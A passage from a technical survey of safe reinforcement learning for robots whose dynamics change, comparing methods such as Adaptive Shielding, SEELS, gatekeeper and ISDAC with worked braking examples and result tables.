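| SafeDPA | 90% | 100% | 75% |
| SafeDPA without real data | 70% | 45% | 34% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with a collision penalty | 50% | 25% | 25% |

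The real data helped, but a quarter of the runs without a load were still unsafe, even though the tuning data was also collected without a load. The paper's abstract claims a 300% increase in the safety rate over earlier methods, but the averages in the table are 33% for earlier methods and 88% for this one, an increase of about 165%.

### The function encoder in Adaptive Shielding

Adaptive Shielding, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose, infers the dynamics with a function encoder. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of k functions:

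ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The functions g are neural networks that stay the same under all dynamics. Only the coefficients b change, and fitting them to recent transitions is a least-squares problem:

b = G⁻¹y

Entry (i, j) of the matrix G is the average product of g_i and g_j over the recorded transitions, and entry i of y is the average product of g_i and the observed next state. The calculation inverts only a small k × k matrix, so the robot can repeat it as data arrive.

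A single function, g, would be enough for the braking robot. Suppose the control step is 0.02 seconds and the model predicts the change in speed per step. Let g be −0.196 m/s times the brake command, where 0.196 is 9.81 × 0.02 and the command runs from 0 to 1. The fitted coefficient is then the friction coefficient. For example, if one step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.078 m/s, the fit gives 0.4. If the robot hasn't braked, g is zero at every step and the fit divides zero by zero.

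Kwon and colleagues trained the functions in advance on 1,000 episodes from an existing policy. Under dynamics outside the training range, the encoder's predictions were about as accurate as those of models given the true parameters. The policy receives the coefficients as part of its input, and the filter uses the encoder's predictions.

### The safety-regularised objective

Adaptive Shielding also changes how the policy trains. It adds a safety score, with weight α, to the usual estimate of future reward:

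Q_aug = Q_R + αQ_safe

Q_safe is minus the share of the state's expected future cost that comes from actions near a. It equals minus the expected future cost of those actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take them, divided by the state's expected future cost over all actions plus a tiny constant. The score therefore always lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.1, and coasts with probability 0.2 at an expected cost of 2. Braking contributes 0.08 of the total expected cost of 0.48 and coasting contributes 0.4, so their scores are −0.17 and −0.83, and training shifts the policy towards braking. Because the score is a share, it doesn't depend on the scale of the cost, unlike a Lagrange multiplier.

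Because the score weights each action by its probability, the extra term can favour a dangerous action that the policy rarely takes. If the policy coasts only 1% of the time, coasting contributes 0.02 and braking 0.099, which gives scores of −0.17 for coasting and −0.83 for braking. Kwon and colleagues describe this preference for rarely tried actions as a form of exploration. The underlying algorithm's cost penalty still discourages coasting, but the score alone would not eliminate rare, severe risks.

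They prove that the new objective ranks policies with no violations in the same order as the reward does, because the score is zero for all of them. This doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

### The risk forecast and its conformal margin

At run time, the filter first checks whether the robot is so far from every hazard that no single step could cause a violation. If so, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and computes

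score = predicted clearance − 2LΓ

Here Γ is a bound on the prediction error, and L is how fast the clearance can change with the state. L is 1 when the clearance is a distance. The factor of 2 covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle. With a predicted clearance of 0.10 m, an action passes if Γ is 0.03 m and fails if Γ is 0.06 m. The filter picks at random among the best actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the action with the highest score.

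The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, which sorts the errors of t earlier predictions from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With δ = 0.02 and 100 earlier errors, Γ is the 99th smallest. If the earlier errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next error stays within Γ with probability at least 98%. Consecutive errors from a moving robot are not exchangeable, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version, which widens the bound after an error exceeds it and narrows it otherwise.

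Their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps:

average cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

The term ε̄ is the average probability that no action passes the check. If some action always passes, the limit is 2%. If no action passes at one step in twenty, the limit rises to 6.9%. The theorem assumes that the error bound holds with probability 1 − δ at each step, and it doesn't limit ε̄. The paper reports how often the preliminary check failed, which is a different quantity.

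The short forecast can make ε̄ large. The filter usually predicts one or two steps ahead. At 2 m/s, the braking robot covers 0.08 m in two steps, but at friction 0.4 it needs 0.51 m to stop. When it is 0.3 m from the obstacle, every action still passes the check although a collision is unavoidable, and a few steps later no action passes.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the adaptation period, because it concerns an average over an infinite run, which a hundred unsafe steps after a change don't affect. In the experiments, each episode has new dynamics, and the method collects errors for the first 100 steps without applying the conformal margin. Those steps are the first tenth of a 1,000-step episode, when the dynamics are least familiar.

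### Results on seen and unseen dynamics

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with three seeds. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. The competing methods received the true parameters, while Adaptive Shielding had to infer them. One of the competing methods was RCPO, a multiplier method that was also the base algorithm for Adaptive Shielding.

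The table gives the share of unsafe steps near the end of training. For Adaptive Shielding, it shows the range over settings with 5, 10, 20 and 50 sampled actions. The last column compares the running times of the trained policies.

| Task | RCPO | Adaptive Shielding | Extra time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% | 13% |
| Point robot, Button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% | 35% |
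| Point robot, Push | 0.63% | 0.51–0.90% | 45% |
| Point robot, Circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% | 5% |
| Car, Goal | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% | 28% |
| Car, Button | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% | 35% |
| Car, Push | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% | 39% |
| Car, Circle | 1.58% | 1.28–1.88% | 18% |

Adaptive Shielding had fewer unsafe steps than RCPO in all four settings on only two of the eight tasks. Sampling more actions didn't consistently help, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to chance in the sampling and to large prediction errors. The gain was much clearer on the point robot's Circle task with PPOLag as the base algorithm, where the share of unsafe steps fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. The safety-regularised objective alone, with α = 1, reduced it to 2.2%, so the filter may have added little there.

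For the test on unseen dynamics, the parameters were set to 0.15 to 0.3 times or 1.7 to 2.5 times their normal values, and most tasks gained two extra hazards. In the paper's plots, the full method earns high reward with few unsafe steps on all tasks. Some other methods were also safe but earned less. In another test, on a running robot with 14 hidden parameters, the method balanced reward and cost better than RCPO did with the true parameters. All of these experiments were in simulation.

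### Dividing the remaining budget among future steps

Adaptive Shielding tries to prevent every unsafe step, so it doesn't keep track of how much of a budget the robot has used. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, turns the unused budget into a limit for the next step:

τ = (B/N) × 1/(1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the remaining budget, N the number of steps left and R the predicted risk. The ratio ρ compares how fast the environment will probably change with how fast the agent can adapt, and α and β are constants. A filter rejects actions whose predicted cost exceeds τ.

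With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025 if R is 0 and ρ is at most 1. If a change in dynamics then causes a cost of 10 in the first 100 steps, the limit drops to 15/900, or 0.017. With R = 1, ρ = 2 and both constants equal to 1, it drops to 0.006. Later caution in the same run thus compensates for the early violation. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sets a limit for each step from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context.

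If the true cost of every step stays within its limit, the total can't exceed the budget in any run, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average across runs. But the filter relies on costs predicted from the estimated context, and if that estimate is outdated, the predicted cost of an action can be too low.

The rule also works better for gradual costs than for collisions. If an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe step costs 0, any limit below 1 forbids all unsafe steps. With the simple limit B/N and no violations so far, the rule forbids unsafe steps until about the last 25 steps, then allows every remaining step to be unsafe.

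Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated motorway merge, where it had fewer violations than methods with fixed constraints or no constraints. The detector read the context (traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise) directly from the simulator, so the experiment tests how the method uses a context but hardly tests how it infers one. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also forecasts the context to set constraints in advance, and lists CASRL among the closest earlier methods. Forecasting helps with changes that follow a pattern, such as rush-hour traffic, but not with unexpected changes, such as an oil spill.

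### Old data after a change

An estimate of the new dynamics lags when the data still include experience from the old dynamics. Suppose the braking robot has made ten full stops from 2 m/s at friction 0.8 and one at friction 0.4. The stop on the slippery floor takes twice as long, so it provides twice as many braking steps. A least-squares fit to all the steps gives a friction of 0.73. With 0.4 m of clearance, this estimate implies a safe speed limit of 2.4 m/s, but the true limit is 1.77 m/s. The robot would need 15 stops on the slippery floor to bring the estimate down to 0.5.

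A sliding window limits this problem to the length of the window, which is 0.4 seconds for the Go2. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time. With a shorter window, the estimate adapts sooner but is noisier. If each measured change in speed has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the friction estimate has a standard deviation of 0.06 with 20 braking steps and 0.11 with five. The latter is more than a quarter of the true value on the slippery floor.

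In simulated tests by Kumar and colleagues, the parameters had a 1% chance of changing at each step. If they all changed together, about 40% of the 50-step windows contained a change and so mixed old data with new. The learned context still worked well, so some mixing is tolerable for walking. The real robot crossed an oily surface in 90% of runs, but the context changed only after its feet had begun to slip. If the constraint forbids slipping, the robot has already violated it by the time the context changes.

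### Dynamics outside the training range

Even a correct estimate doesn't guarantee a suitable action. Kwon and colleagues trained six safe learning algorithms on the point robot, with parameters that were either fixed or changed every episode, and gave the algorithms the true values as input. The total cost during training was still higher when the parameters changed (38.4, compared with 18.0 when they were fixed), and the return was lower (16.5, compared with 25.9).

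The estimate may also be wrong when the true dynamics fall outside the training range. Suppose an encoder was trained only on frictions from 0.4 to 0.8 and outputs 0.4 when the true value is 0.3. The robot then drives at up to 1.77 m/s with 0.4 m of clearance, but needs 0.53 m to stop at that speed. Unlike the error from old data, which disappears after half a second, this one persists. The robot can exceed its budget until someone retrains the encoder or another safeguard intervenes.

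A function encoder can sometimes extrapolate. In the one-function braking example, the fit would correctly return 0.3 and the filter could use it, but the policy would still receive an input it had never seen in training. If the change is of a new kind, such as brakes that fail on one side only, there may be no coefficient that describes it. Prediction errors then stay high, and a controller can respond by slowing down.

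A policy can still work outside the range of conditions it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues trained their robot with payloads of up to 6 kg, and the real robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although each test had only five trials.

### Conformal margins after a change

If the dynamics change in the middle of an episode, the errors that determine the conformal margin come from the old dynamics, so the 98% probability no longer applies. How fast the margin recovers depends on how many past errors it is computed from. With δ = 0.02 and the latest 100 errors, the margin is the second largest error, so two large new errors will widen it, whereas with 1,000 errors it takes 20. The adaptive version responds to misses directly, but it controls only their long-run frequency. A rate of 2% allows 20 misses in 1,000 steps, and all 20 may come right after the change.

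The margin can also be too small when the robot changes what it is doing. While it drives at a steady speed, its predictions are accurate on any floor, so the recorded errors are small. The first hard stop on a slippery floor then produces much larger errors. If the robot brakes during only 2% of its steps, the bound could fail at every braking step and still hold 98% of the time.

A wider margin helps only if the filter applies it while the robot can still stop. After that, the filter rejects every action and falls back on the least bad one.

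### Different dynamics with the same data

No encoder can infer the friction from steady driving, because the data are the same on every floor. Rapid Motor Adaptation, SafeDPA and the Go2 method train their adaptation modules to minimise squared error. When the data are uninformative, such a module tends to output the average of the plausible values. If friction is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the average is 0.6, and a robot travelling at 2.17 m/s would seem able to stop within 0.4 m of clearance. On a floor with a friction of 0.4, it would still be moving at 1.25 m/s when it hit the obstacle.

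A controller can plan for the lowest plausible friction instead only if it has a measure of how uncertain its estimate is. CASRL's sampled predictions can provide this measure in principle, if the model's uncertainty is realistic.

Braking can leave the cause of a change ambiguous, since worn brakes and a slippery floor both weaken deceleration. A learned context can treat the two as the same without harm as long as the robot brakes in a straight line. The difference matters when the robot has to swerve, because a slippery floor also reduces the tyres' sideways grip. If the floor is slippery but the filter is based on a model of worn brakes, it might rely on a swerve that the robot can't make. To detect the loss of grip in time, the robot would have to try a turn while it still has room to slide.

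## Probing the new dynamics at a risk to the constraint

A brake command slows the robot and also produces data about the friction. In 1961 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called the problem of choosing actions with both effects in mind "dual control". Probing, which means acting partly to gather data, can itself violate the constraint because the robot must act before it has learned what the action will do.

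If a controller trusts its estimate too soon, it picks a speed that is safe only if the estimate is right, which leads to constraint violations. If it is too cautious, it never collects the data that would show a higher speed to be safe, so it keeps earning less reward than it could.

### Brake tests at different speeds

Suppose the friction is either 0.8 or 0.4, and the braking robot's controller gives each value a probability of 0.5. The nearest obstacle is 0.4 m ahead. The robot brakes fully from 1 m/s and measures its stopping distance. The distance should be 0.064 m at high friction and 0.127 m at low friction, so the test is safe either way.

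Suppose the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and the robot measures exactly 0.064 m. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high friction is now

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.127 − 0.064)² / (2 × 0.03²))) ≈ 0.90

A second test with the same result would raise the probability to about 0.99. Real results vary more, and on a high-friction floor about one test in seven gives a distance closer to the low-friction prediction than to the high-friction one.

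The speed of the test makes a large difference. The last column assumes that the robot stops exactly where it should at friction 0.8.

| Test speed | Stop at friction 0.8 | Stop at friction 0.4 | Safe with 0.4 m of clearance? | Belief in high friction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.016 m | 0.032 m | yes | 0.54 |
| 1 m/s | 0.064 m | 0.127 m | yes | 0.90 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.143 m | 0.287 m | yes | above 0.999 |
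| 2 m/s | 0.255 m | 0.510 m | only at friction 0.8 | above 0.999 |

The gap between the two predictions grows with the square of the speed, and the exponent in the formula grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the speed makes the exponent 16 times larger. The robot would need 21 such results at 0.5 m/s to raise its belief to 0.95, but only one at 1.5 m/s. Testing at 2 m/s would raise the belief very little further, and it would cause a collision with probability 0.5.

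If the controller treats a 0.90 belief that the floor has high friction as certainty after the test at 1 m/s, and speeds up to 2.5 m/s, there is a 10% chance that the floor is slippery and the robot will hit the next obstacle. If the constraint allows a 5% chance of collision, the robot needs a second test before speeding up. A robot that never tests, or tests only at 0.5 m/s, has to stay below 1.77 m/s. It doesn't collide, but on a high-friction floor it drives 29% slower than it safely could.

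Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how much of the task remains. Suppose a test at 1.5 m/s takes 2 seconds and the robot has 100 m left to drive. On a high-friction floor, the result lets it finish in 40 seconds instead of 56. Since high friction has a probability of 0.5, the expected saving is about 8 seconds. With only 10 m left, the expected saving is 0.8 seconds, less than the test takes. The expected saving equals the test time when about 24 m remain.

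This calculation is easy because there are two friction values and one test. In general, an exact solution would have to consider every sequence of future measurements and the best response to each. This is impractical for most robots, so the methods below simplify the problem in different ways.

### Exploring until the task is safe

One simplification is to explore first and do the task afterwards. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for problems such as a free-flying robot moving cargo of unknown mass on a space station. At first there may be no route to the goal that is safe for every plausible payload. The paper's algorithm, SEELS, makes the robot explore near its starting point until there is one.

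SEELS predicts the next state by adding a learned correction, θᵀφ(x, u), to a known physical model. The functions φ are neural networks trained in advance on data from many payloads, and only the coefficients θ change during the task. This resembles the function encoder in Adaptive Shielding, but SEELS also tracks uncertainty in the coefficients by constructing a confidence set, a range that should, with high probability, contain the true coefficients at all times.

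The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely for every θ in the confidence set and every disturbance within known limits. If it finds one, the robot carries it out.
2. Otherwise, it plans an exploratory trajectory that is equally safe, returns to the starting region and gathers as much information as possible.
3. It updates θ with the new data, which usually shrinks the confidence set, and tries again.

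For each dimension of the state, the information from one step is

½ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where Λ is a matrix that grows as data accumulate. In the one-function model of the braking robot, φ is −0.196 m/s times the brake command. If the friction estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the speed noise is 0.05 m/s per step, a step of full braking scores 0.24, half braking scores 0.07 and coasting scores 0. The planner therefore prefers hard braking wherever it is safe, and the score falls as the estimate improves.

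Lew and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot meets every constraint for the whole task, however long it takes. It also always has a safe exploratory plan, and it reaches the goal if a safe route eventually becomes available. Many earlier methods limited only the probability of a violation at each step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, a 100-step run would be safe only 37% of the time.

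The proof relies on three main assumptions. The robot must start in a region where a known controller can keep it for every possible payload. The functions φ must be able to represent the true dynamics exactly. The initial uncertainty about θ must be wide enough to include the true value with the required probability. Engineers can check the last two on held-out data, but the check covers only the kinds of dynamics in those data. A jammed thruster might break both assumptions if the training data varied only the payload.

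In simulation, the robot's total mass ranged from 25 to 60 kg, and the payload shifted the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. The table gives the share of 250 random runs in which the robot reached the goal without violating any constraint.

| Method | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| SEELS, δ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| SEELS, δ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Same algorithm with random functions for φ, δ = 0.1 | 59.6% | 54.4% |
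| Average θ, no exploration | 19.6% | 37.2% |

The last method heads straight for the goal using the average coefficients, and it allows only for random disturbances, not for error in its estimate of θ. It hit an obstacle in about 60% of the low-noise runs. It did better with more noise, probably because the larger margin it left for disturbances also covered some of the error in θ. SEELS usually needed two or three rounds of exploration.

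The second assumption failed with the random functions, which could not represent the dynamics well enough. As a result, the algorithm succeeded less than 60% of the time, although its target was still 90%. After an unfamiliar change, a robot may have no warning that its model is equally poor.

Even with trained functions, these results don't fully confirm the theorem. With high noise and δ = 0.1, the success rate was exactly the required 90%, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. With low noise, changing δ made no difference. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of those failures came from the way SEELS approximates the reachable sets. It simulates 1,000 or 2,500 random combinations of coefficients and disturbances, which can miss the extremes, whereas the theorem assumes that the sets contain every possible outcome.

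### Detours that pass a safety and budget check

SEELS postpones the task while the robot explores. Other dual control methods explore during the task, usually by adding a bonus for information to the objective. The bonus's weight is hard to choose, since too large a weight causes wasteful detours and too small a one leaves the uncertainty in place. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) instead decide on each detour separately. Their controller builds on gatekeeper, an earlier safety method that lets a robot follow a plan only after checking it.

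The controller starts with a known range for each unknown parameter, such as the drag coefficient of a quadrotor. It then repeats the following cycle:

- It plans a backup trajectory to the goal. Around this trajectory it computes a tube, a set of states that contains the quadrotor's true path for every parameter value in the range and every disturbance up to a known limit. The whole tube must be safe.

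- It plans detours designed to reveal the parameters, which last 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. Each one has to rejoin the backup trajectory at the end.

- It computes a tube around each detour and rejects the detour if the tube is unsafe. It also rejects detours that would take the mission over budget.

- It commits to the remaining detour with the best score, which is the predicted reduction in the parameter ranges, discounted for longer detours. If none remains, the quadrotor follows the backup trajectory.

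- It uses the new data to rule out parameter values that no permitted disturbance could reconcile with the measurements.

The budget in this method limits the cost of the mission, such as control effort and distance from the goal. It is not the safety budget d. Safety is a separate, state-wise constraint.

The predicted reduction depends on which parameter values the test might fail to distinguish. Two values may be indistinguishable if their predicted measurements differ by no more than twice the disturbance limit. Under full braking, the robot decelerates at 9.81μ m/s². If disturbances can change this by up to 0.5 m/s², two friction values may be indistinguishable when their decelerations differ by up to 1 m/s², or about 0.10 in friction. Indistinguishable values could lie on both sides of the true one, so a full brake test is guaranteed to leave a range no wider than 0.20, half the width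 of the original range of 0.4 to 0.8. With half braking, this bound is 0.41, so the test may not narrow the range at all.

Naveed and colleagues prove that the quadrotor stays in the safe set for the whole mission and that the planned cost stays within budget. This guarantee holds for every parameter value in the starting range, not just with high probability. It requires perfect measurements of the state, a quadrotor that stays in its tubes, and dynamics that depend linearly on the unknown parameters. It also assumes that narrowing the parameter range never raises the backup trajectory's cost. Unlike SEELS, the method needs a safe, within-budget route to the goal from the start, so the controller can't begin if the initial range is too wide for such a route to exist.

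In simulation, the mission cost was 82.5% of the cost with a controller that kept the original range throughout, below the 110% that the budget allowed. The range for the drag coefficient shrank by 88%. In a second test, the quadrotor flew through a narrow corridor with two unknown drag coefficients. The range shrank by 88.8% for one coefficient but only 34% for the other. The planner does not account for safety when it designs detours, so many of them failed the check in the corridor. A robot may therefore learn least in the tightest spaces, where an error in its model is most dangerous.

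Planning is also fairly slow. A backup trajectory took between 0.1 and 1 second to compute, and a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 0.2 to 2 m in that time. The robot can follow its previous plan in the meantime, but that plan is safe only if the true parameters are still within the range used to compute it.

### What probing adds to ordinary data

The 2025 quadrotor tests don't show how much of the gain came from probing, because the competing controller didn't learn at all. A controller that learns passively, from data the normal mission produces, might have done as well. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*. Their new version, Dual-gatekeeper, uses an exploration budget to limit the extra predicted cost of detours.

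The table gives mission costs in four simulated tests as a percentage of the cost without learning. The method in the third column adds a weighted bonus for information to its objective.

| Test | Passive learning | Weighted bonus | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first course | 70.9% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| Quadrotor, second course | 78.2% | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| Quadrotor, third course | 78.2% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
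| Racing car | 14.9% | 15.3% | 14.5% |

Learning improved performance much more than probing did. On the racing track, where the tyre friction was unknown, a lap took 245 seconds without learning, 77.1 seconds with passive learning and 76.4 seconds with Dual-gatekeeper. Probing clearly helped only on the first quadrotor course. The weighted bonus did worse than passive learning in every test, although it narrowed the parameter ranges slightly more. In the race, it spent 71 seconds or more on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper.

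Passive learning probably did well because normal operation was already informative. A quadrotor experiences drag whenever it moves, and a racing car constantly uses its tyres' grip. Passive data narrowed the ranges by at least 98% in all four tests. Steady driving gives the braking robot no information about friction, so probing should matter more there, but none of these experiments included a parameter that stays hidden during normal operation.

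### A safety check by simulation

The racing car also needed a different safety check, because no backup trajectory was safe by construction. The fallback was to drive slowly along the centre of the track, and the car might skid before it got there. Dual-gatekeeper therefore simulates each plan, including the return to the fallback, 1,000 times with random frictions and disturbances. It computes an upper limit on the failure probability from the number of failures and accepts the plan only if this limit is below a tolerance ε.

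The controller may test up to 64 plans at each decision, and an unsafe one could pass by luck, so the upper confidence limit on each plan's failure probability has to account for the number of tests. Even a plan with no failures in 1,000 simulations gets a limit of 0.71%. To approve a plan at a tolerance of 0.5%, the controller would need about 1,430 simulations with no failures.

In one set of tests, the true friction was 0.45 and the controller had narrowed the range to between 0.45 and 0.58. The table compares the plans it selected at three tolerances.

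| Tolerance ε | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Upper limit on failure probability | Result over eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.71% | no violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.08% | tyre-force violation |
| 10% | 66 | 9.45% | tyre-force violation |

Both plans with some simulated failures led to a violation. Naveed and colleagues point out that this is consistent with a failure probability above zero, but the violations may not have been bad luck. The simulations drew friction evenly from the whole range, while the true value was at the bottom. If low friction alone caused the 22 failures, they would all have come from frictions below about 0.453, and at 0.45 the plan would fail every time. The average failure rate over plausible frictions can therefore be low even if the plan always fails at the true friction. Similarly, a policy trained on many floors can meet its budget on average and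 still collide at every stop on one of them.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the quadrotor. It limits the risk of each decision but not of a whole lap, and it covers the constraints only at the simulated time steps. If a car carries out 20 plans and each has a 5% chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one. The limit in SEELS covers the entire task, so it is more suitable when a single violation is unacceptable.

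### Belief as part of the state

A more complete approach includes the controller's uncertainty in the decision problem. Li and colleagues, whose tests with a simulated running robot were described earlier, define an information state s = (x, b), where x is the physical state and b is a belief that assigns a probability to each possible task. In their framework, tasks can differ in reward, constraint or dynamics, so b could describe the friction.

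The probability of staying safe from a given physical state can depend on the belief about the dynamics. At 2 m/s and 0.4 m from an obstacle, the braking robot can stop in time only if friction is high. The probability that it stays safe is 0.5 before the test at 1 m/s and 0.90 after a result that favours high friction.

Li and colleagues define the safety value Q(s, u) as the probability of never violating the constraint after action u. The best achievable values, marked with an asterisk, satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow:

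Q*(s, u) = g(s) Σ_o P(o | s, u) V*(s′), with V*(s) = max_u Q*(s, u)

Here g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and o is the next observation. The new information state s′ contains the new physical state and the belief updated by Bayes' rule. The equation therefore accounts for what the robot will learn before it chooses its next action.

A probe can raise the safety value if the robot will later face a choice that depends on the friction. Suppose the braking robot carries a tall load that topples at decelerations above 5 m/s². A ramp will soon bring it to 1.5 m/s with an obstacle 0.4 m ahead. At friction 0.8, full braking would topple the load, so the robot must use half braking. At friction 0.4, half braking would take 0.57 m, so it must brake fully. Without a probe, either choice is safe with probability 0.5.

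Before the ramp, the robot could try half braking from 1 m/s. It would stop in 0.13 m at high friction and 0.25 m at low friction, and the load would stay upright in both cases. With the same measurement error of 0.03 m, the robot would then make the right choice about 98% of the time. The Bellman equation averages over the possible results, so the safety value of the test is 0.98.

In the original braking example, by contrast, testing cannot raise the safety value, because the robot can drive slowly forever, which already has a value of 1. The reason to test is to earn more reward.

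### The discounted safety value

The Bellman equation for permanent safety is hard to use for learning because it can have more than one solution. For instance, a value of 0 everywhere satisfies it, even if the robot can in fact stay safe. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a safety discount factor γ_h between 0 and 1:

Q*(s, u) = (1 − γ_h) g(s) + γ_h g(s) Σ_o P(o | s, u) V*(s′)

This version has a single solution, and each exact update multiplies an estimate's error by at most γ_h. If the episode ended with probability 1 − γ_h after every step, the discounted value would be the probability of reaching the end without a violation. For any fixed policy, this value approaches the probability of permanent safety as γ_h approaches 1.

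For γ_h below 1, the discounted value can greatly overstate long-run safety. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step. It will almost surely violate the constraint eventually, so its permanent safety value is 0. Its discounted value is 0.91 with γ_h = 0.99 and 0.50 with γ_h = 0.999. A filter that requires a value of at least 0.9 would therefore accept the policy with γ_h = 0.99 but reject it with γ_h = 0.999.

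### From the theory to ISDAC

The learning algorithm based on this theory is called Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic, or ISDAC. It replaces the exact belief with a context encoder that outputs a normal distribution over a learned task variable ξ. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a safety policy to maximise the safety value, each with its own critic.

During training, a Lagrange multiplier penalises the task policy when the safety critic gives its actions a value below 1 − δ, where δ is a small constant. The critic also filters actions during training and testing. At each step, the algorithm draws a value of ξ and an action from the task policy. If the action's safety value is below 1 − δ, the safety policy chooses the action instead. All network weights stay fixed during testing, so the robot adapts only through the encoder.

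The theory behind ISDAC is a form of dual control partly because the belief changes after each observation. ISDAC leaves this out of its training target for the safety critic, which uses the same draw of ξ for the next state as for the current one. The critic's estimates therefore don't account for how a probe could improve the belief. In the ramp example, half braking would look safe under a draw that stands for high friction, and full braking would look safe under one that stands for low friction, so neither draw would give the robot a reason to test first.

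A single draw also doesn't show how uncertain the encoder is. If the encoder assigns high friction a probability of only 0.5, about half the draws will represent high friction, and the filter may accept a speed of 2 m/s on about half the steps. Passing the mean and spread of the distribution to the critic would at least give it a measure of that uncertainty.

The theorems cover only exact beliefs and exact safety values, while ISDAC learns approximations of both with neural networks. An error in the critic can make the filter accept an unsafe action, and the safety policy that replaces a rejected action has no guarantee either.

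### Results on HalfCheetah

Li and colleagues compared ISDAC with two other methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. PEARL is a standard meta-reinforcement-learning method that infers a task variable from recent experience but has no safety constraint. PEARL-Lagrangian adds a learned cost critic and a multiplier to limit the expected total cost. All three methods used the same hyperparameters and three random seeds.

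In the first environment, the robot earned reward for running either forwards or backwards, with a speed limit of 6. In the second, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half of the target range was above the limit. There were 100 training targets and 30 test targets.

In the paper's learning curves, PEARL earned high reward but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations, but the number was still well above zero. ISDAC had almost none in either environment, and its reward was competitive. It did about as well as PEARL for target speeds below the limit, and gave up reward for higher targets to stay within the limit.

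These results support combining a state-wise constraint, a safety critic and a filter, but they don't show which part made the difference. Neither PEARL nor PEARL-Lagrangian had a filter. PEARL-Lagrangian also limits only the expected total cost, and the paper doesn't state the budget it used. A positive budget would permit some unsafe steps. Li and colleagues left out three other safe meta-learning methods because they could not get them to perform well enough with the same amount of experience.

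More importantly, the tasks within each environment differed only in direction or target speed, not in the dynamics or the speed limit, so the robot's safety hardly depended on its belief about the task. A safety critic with no task variable might have worked just as well. Varying friction or payload would test the main idea properly, particularly if the robot could identify them only by taking some risk.

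### Changes during the mission

All these methods assume that the hidden parameter stays fixed while the robot learns it. SEELS and ISDAC assume this for each episode, and the two gatekeeper methods assume it for the whole mission. These methods suit a robot that has just picked up an unknown payload or entered a new building. If the dynamics change again later, what the robot has learned can make it less safe.

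Suppose brake tests have narrowed the friction to between 0.75 and 0.85. With 0.4 m of clearance, the robot can now drive at up to 2.43 m/s. If the friction then drops to 0.4, it needs 0.75 m to stop from that speed. A robot that had never tested the floor would still be driving at 1.77 m/s or less and would stop in time.

The first hard stop would reveal the change. A deceleration of 3.9 m/s², accurate to within 0.5, implies a friction coefficient between 0.35 and 0.45, which doesn't overlap with the learned range. The gatekeeper methods only narrow their ranges, so no parameter value would remain. A controller could respond by returning to the original range, but that would be too late for a robot close to an obstacle.

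One remedy is to widen the range again over time. If the friction can change by at most 0.01 per second, the lower end falls from 0.75 to 0.65 after 10 seconds, and the robot has to slow to 2.26 m/s. Without another test, it is back at 1.77 m/s after 35 seconds. The limit on the rate of change has to come from outside knowledge, like the variation budgets in the theory of changing CMDPs.

A patch of oil has no such limit. A brake test measures the friction under the wheels, and the floor a metre ahead may be different. Wherever there could be oil, the robot has to keep to the speed that is safe at a friction coefficient of 0.4, whatever its earlier tests showed.

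## Meta-training a policy that stays within budget as it is updated

Context encoders and probing leave the policy's weights fixed. If the weights have to change, the robot runs partly adapted policies until the updates are finished. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the initial weights so that a few updates are enough. Safe versions are also designed to keep the adapted policy within the cost budget, and the strictest are designed to keep every intermediate policy within it too.

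Most of these methods build on model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which has two loops. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and adapts them to one training task i, here with a single gradient step:

θ_i = θ + η∇J_i(θ)

J_i is the expected reward on task i, which might be driving at one particular friction. The outer loop then changes θ to improve the average reward of the adapted policies over N tasks:

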